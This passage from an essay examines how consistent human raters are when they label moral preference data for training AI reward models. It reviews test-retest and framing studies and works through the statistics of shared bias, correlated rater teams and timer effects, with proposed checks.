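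In the 44 cleanest cases, the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and one as a real opinion that had not yet settled. They attributed the other four to confusion about the task, such as when someone gave a score of 91 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words.

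These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases themselves, and counted a case as a non-attitude partly because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about it. But a rater might give a greeting 50 because it is nothing special and 100 because there is nothing wrong with it (the score of 10 is harder to explain). Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. This small sample therefore gives no reason to think that moral labels are empty, though it suggests that raters may construct them on the spot.

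### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most worrying claim is that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. To test this, they sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as harm to children. For each person, they compared the spread of scores within a theme with the spread of an equal number of that person's scores drawn at random. If the ratio of the two spreads is near 1, the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes.

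People with above-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average. Because inconsistency correlates with more permissive judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that it isn't random noise.

But nobody answered the same question twice in this test, and varied scores within a theme can reflect care. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests that ranged from benign to plainly harmful. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about how vets recognize cruelty to animals and 90 to a request for a story that revels in it. Another rater gives both requests 90 because both mention cruelty. The first rater is more careful, but that rater's scores vary more within the theme and have a lower average. At least part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from some raters distinguishing among requests while others score whole topics severely.

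The paper's best-known figure is that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. It comes from a simulation that drew five raters at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent) when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7.3 per cent) when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent is the sum of the two, so removing the inconsistent raters seems to flip about 11 per cent of verdicts. Even this may be high for ordinary data, since Li and colleagues aimed to take nearly two-thirds of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can easily change the majority.

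None of this shows how piecework affects labels. The participants were crowdworkers in research projects, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare different rates of pay or time limits. Their results are better evidence that ratings can be unstable than that any particular working condition makes them unstable.

### The same question a week later

A more direct way to measure steadiness is to ask people the same moral question again. Psychologists call the consistency of their answers test-retest reliability. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people on Prolific six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later, changing the characters' names to make them harder to recognize. Participants answered on a seven-point scale and received a flat $1 each time.

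On average, 14 per cent of verdicts crossed from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent for one about gas. Of the participants, 54 per cent reversed at least one verdict, so the reversals did not come from just a few erratic people. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of such dilemmas.

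People can reasonably change a verdict when they find a better reason, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. If better reasons explained the changes, most people should have kept their new verdicts. Instead, those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Participants who said thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

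Two studies of kidney transplants come closer to the format of preference labels. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some comparisons appeared repeatedly, with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their details reordered.

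People departed from their own usual choice 1 per cent of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time when opinion was divided. They had to confirm each choice after making it, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. So they rarely regarded a choice as a slip when they made it, even if they would choose the other patient the next day.

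An average over all of a rater's work could easily hide this pattern. A rater who judges 95 clear items and five like the father's case might look almost perfectly consistent overall while being quite inconsistent on those five.

The rate of 14 per cent also understates how often two labels would conflict. If a rater gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the chance that two of their labels on the same item disagree is

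2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

or 24 per cent, assuming that what they chose last time doesn't influence them.

Better working conditions don't seem to remove the problem. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney study and paid participants $12 an hour. They analysed only the 404 people who had passed the attention checks and given valid answers in at least three sessions. Even these people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and were less consistent on harder ones. No group was paid piece rates, so the study can't show whether hourly pay helped a little.

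People who took longer over a comparison were, if anything, slightly less steady in their answers, even after Keswani and colleagues allowed for how difficult each person seemed to find it. People chose how long to take and may have lingered when they felt torn, so this doesn't show that taking more time makes them unsteady. But it is a reason not to assume that people who answer slowly have settled on their answer.

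Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found something similar in an experiment with students. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour's training. The annotators judged answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset twice, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each answer separately.

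The student annotators' choices between answers matched their own scores only 60 per cent of the time, barely more often than two different annotators made the same choice (59 per cent). Most mismatches were mild, with a preference in one format and a tie in the other. An annotator's choice and scores favoured opposite answers 12 per cent of the time.

If a company uses only the total, it may matter little that individual raters change their answers. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A for the father's case. A week later, eight of them have switched to B and eight others have switched to A. Sixteen raters have changed their answers, but the total is still 70. A steady total is therefore poor evidence that the raters have settled opinions, let alone the agreement over time that Rawls wanted. But if the changes cancel out like this, more labels give a better estimate of how the group tends to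 choose.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Two pairs of requests in PluriHarms show the difference between individual and shared error. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the requests in each pair equivalent. One pair is about how to search an app for security weaknesses, and the other is about the reactor.

| Pair of requests | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording |
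|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Nuclear reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally unsteady on both pairs. On the security requests, some people's scores went up with the new wording and others' went down, so the average hardly moved. On the reactor requests, more scores went down, and the average fell by 15 points. Another thousand raters would give a more precise estimate of each average, but there is no reason to expect them to close that gap. (Some raters may have seen a real difference, since only one version asks to ignore alarms.)

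Wording often shifts many people's moral judgments in the same direction. In a classic experiment, psychologists asked participants to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between a health programme that would save 200 of them for certain and a gamble with the same expected result. The certain programme was chosen by 72 per cent of participants when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

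*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on wording of this kind, with almost 50,000 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in studies that showed each wording to a different group, or 0.22 after a correction for unpublished results. By the usual conversion, the corrected effect would turn an even split into about 60–40. The largest review of haste and intuition implies a shift to only 54–46, so a company worried about shared bias should check the wording of its form as well as its timer.

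Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to working conditions. They use "rater state" for a person's mood, attention and self-control while judging. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would choose A in an ordinary state, f the fraction of labels that come from raters in an altered state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the chance of choosing A. The share that the company observes is then

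p = p₀ + f × δ

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the observed share choosing A rises by 3 points. Buying more labels doesn't reduce this shift, because the formula doesn't include the number of labels. If strain pushed raters equally toward and away from A, the average δ would be zero and the observed share wouldn't change.

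Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained strain will come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval, above all when the user is distressed, lonely or grieving. The father's case fits this description well, so by their prediction strained raters would prefer A.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis without direct evidence, and its values for f and δ are illustrative. The formula is still useful because it applies equally well to haste, question order, or anything else that pushes many raters in the same direction.

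### One bias, two rounds of labels

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters would choose A after careful thought. A tight timer lowers this by 15 points, perhaps because hurried raters fall back on the rule that lying is wrong. If the company collects 1,000 independent labels, it should expect about 45 per cent for A. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the result, is

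√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. The result will therefore usually fall between 42 and 48 per cent, and the company will be fairly sure that most raters prefer B. With 10,000 labels the standard error falls to 0.5 points. The company is then even surer of the 45 per cent, and no closer to the 60. A reward model that fits these labels under the Bradley–Terry formula will score B above A, when careful judgments would have led it to score A above B.

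A few years later, the company relabels the case. The table shows what it could expect in three situations.

| Situation | Share for A after careful thought | Effect of the timer | Expected share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60% | −15 points | 45% |
| Second round: opinion has changed, same timer | 70% | −15 points | 55% |
| Second round: same opinion, more generous timer | 60% | −5 points | 55% |
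| Second round: opinion has changed, tighter timer | 70% | −25 points | 45% |

If opinion has changed but the timer hasn't, the new labels do show the change. The share favouring A rises by ten points, as it would with careful judgments, and A becomes the majority choice. A new round can therefore do more than repeat the old one. But the share is still 15 points too low, so a company that wanted its chatbot to reflect how divided people are would train it on 55 per cent instead of 70.

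In the third row, the company risks mistaking a change in the timer for a change in moral opinion. It might announce that people have become more accepting of comforting lies when a vendor only gave its raters more time. In the last row, opinion has changed, but the tighter timer hides the change completely. The company can't distinguish these situations from the labels alone, and if a vendor sets the timer, the company may not know that it changed.

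The example assumes that the timer lowers support by 15 points whatever its starting level, which makes relabelling look better than it might be. Suppose instead that half the raters think carefully and 60 per cent of them choose A, while the other half go by a reflex against lying and 30 per cent of them choose A. The first round again gives 45 per cent (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30). If support then rises to 70 per cent among the careful raters and stays the same among the others, the second round gives 50 per cent, a rise only half as large as the change in careful opinion.

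The resampling charge is therefore partly right, because new labels collected under the same conditions can't remove a bias that those conditions produce, however many the company buys. How much this matters depends on the size of the bias. Fifteen points is an invented figure, and the experiments on dilemmas suggest an average closer to four. The effect could be much larger, though, when raters run out of time to read.

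### Labels from the same team

The standard error of 1.6 points assumes that the 1,000 labels are independent, and the jury theorem also depends on independence. Raters on one vendor's team may share a manager, a training session and a habit of reading certain rules strictly. If so, their labels are correlated, and each extra label adds less information than an independent one would.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

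effective number of labels = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, who each give one label, and n is the size of each team. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike the labels of teammates are than the labels of raters from different teams. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if teammates always agree. For 1,000 raters in five teams of 200, with ρ at 0.1, the formula gives 1,000/20.9, or about 48.

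Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves the company with only about as much information as 48 independent raters would provide. In the father's case, the standard error grows from 1.6 to about 7 points, so a result of 45 per cent is compatible with anything from about 31 to 59 per cent. If the company hires new teams for the second round, a rise from 45 to 55 per cent could easily be due to chance. Using the same teams again would be better, because their lasting peculiarities would affect both rounds and largely cancel out of the comparison.

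Nobody has measured ρ for preference labels. If it were 0.01, the effective number would be 334 and the standard error under 3 points.

Comparing teams can reveal that one of them is unusually strict, but it can't reveal a bias that all of them share. If all five teams work under the same three-minute limit, and the limit lowers support for A by 15 points in each, the teams will still agree. A company that took this agreement as a sign of quality would miss the bias. To find it, the company has to change the limit for some raters.

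### Repeating items and varying the timer

The cheapest check is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They calculate that 500 repeats at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The kidney studies suggest a company should include contested moral items among the repeats, because every rater would seem consistent if the repeated items were all easy.

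Having raters label the same items again under the same time limit measures only their consistency. It misses raters who never read to the end or who always take "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company meant "accurate". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this kind of misunderstanding.

A company could learn more by varying the time limit when it has items relabelled. After collecting the first labels under the usual limit, it would randomly assign half the raters to the same limit and half to a longer one, with the same hourly pay for both. Suppose 45 per cent choose A at first. If the share stays at 45 per cent in the group with the usual limit and rises to 60 per cent in the group with more time, the 15-point difference is due to the time limit.

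The group with the usual limit is essential, because the retest studies show that many people will change their answers anyway. If a fifth of the raters in each group switch, equally in both directions, the extra time has made no difference to the total. The company would then know that its raters are inconsistent on this case and that a longer timer won't fix it. It could still collect more labels to estimate how its raters lean overall.

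A company could also collect a small set of unhurried labels in every round, to distinguish a change in opinion from the effect of a new timer. In the invented example, the figure for these labels would rise from 60 to 70 per cent if opinion had changed, and stay at 60 if only the vendor's timer had. With 500 such labels in each round, the standard error of the change would be about 3 points if the labels were independent, so a ten-point rise would stand out. At ten minutes each and $15 an hour, they would cost $1,250 in wages per round. Unhurried judgments can be wrong too, but the company would at least be comparing labels made without time pressure in both rounds.

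Some of the evidence may already exist in company records. One GlobalLogic rater described a cut from 30 minutes to 15. If raters there judged any of the same items before and after the cut, the company could compare their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for labels that drift during a session or jump when a vendor changes its policies. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if the labels stayed steady after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes in instructions. A jump would not prove that the raters' state had changed, since a new policy may come with new instructions or different raters.

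Even good repeat data doesn't show why a particular person changed their answer. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered most, and their choices alone could not show which. A company could ask raters for a sentence of explanation whenever their second answer differs from their first. If many write that they hadn't noticed the brother never forgave his father, they need more time to read. If they had noticed it both times and now give more weight to mercy, the new label records a change of mind.
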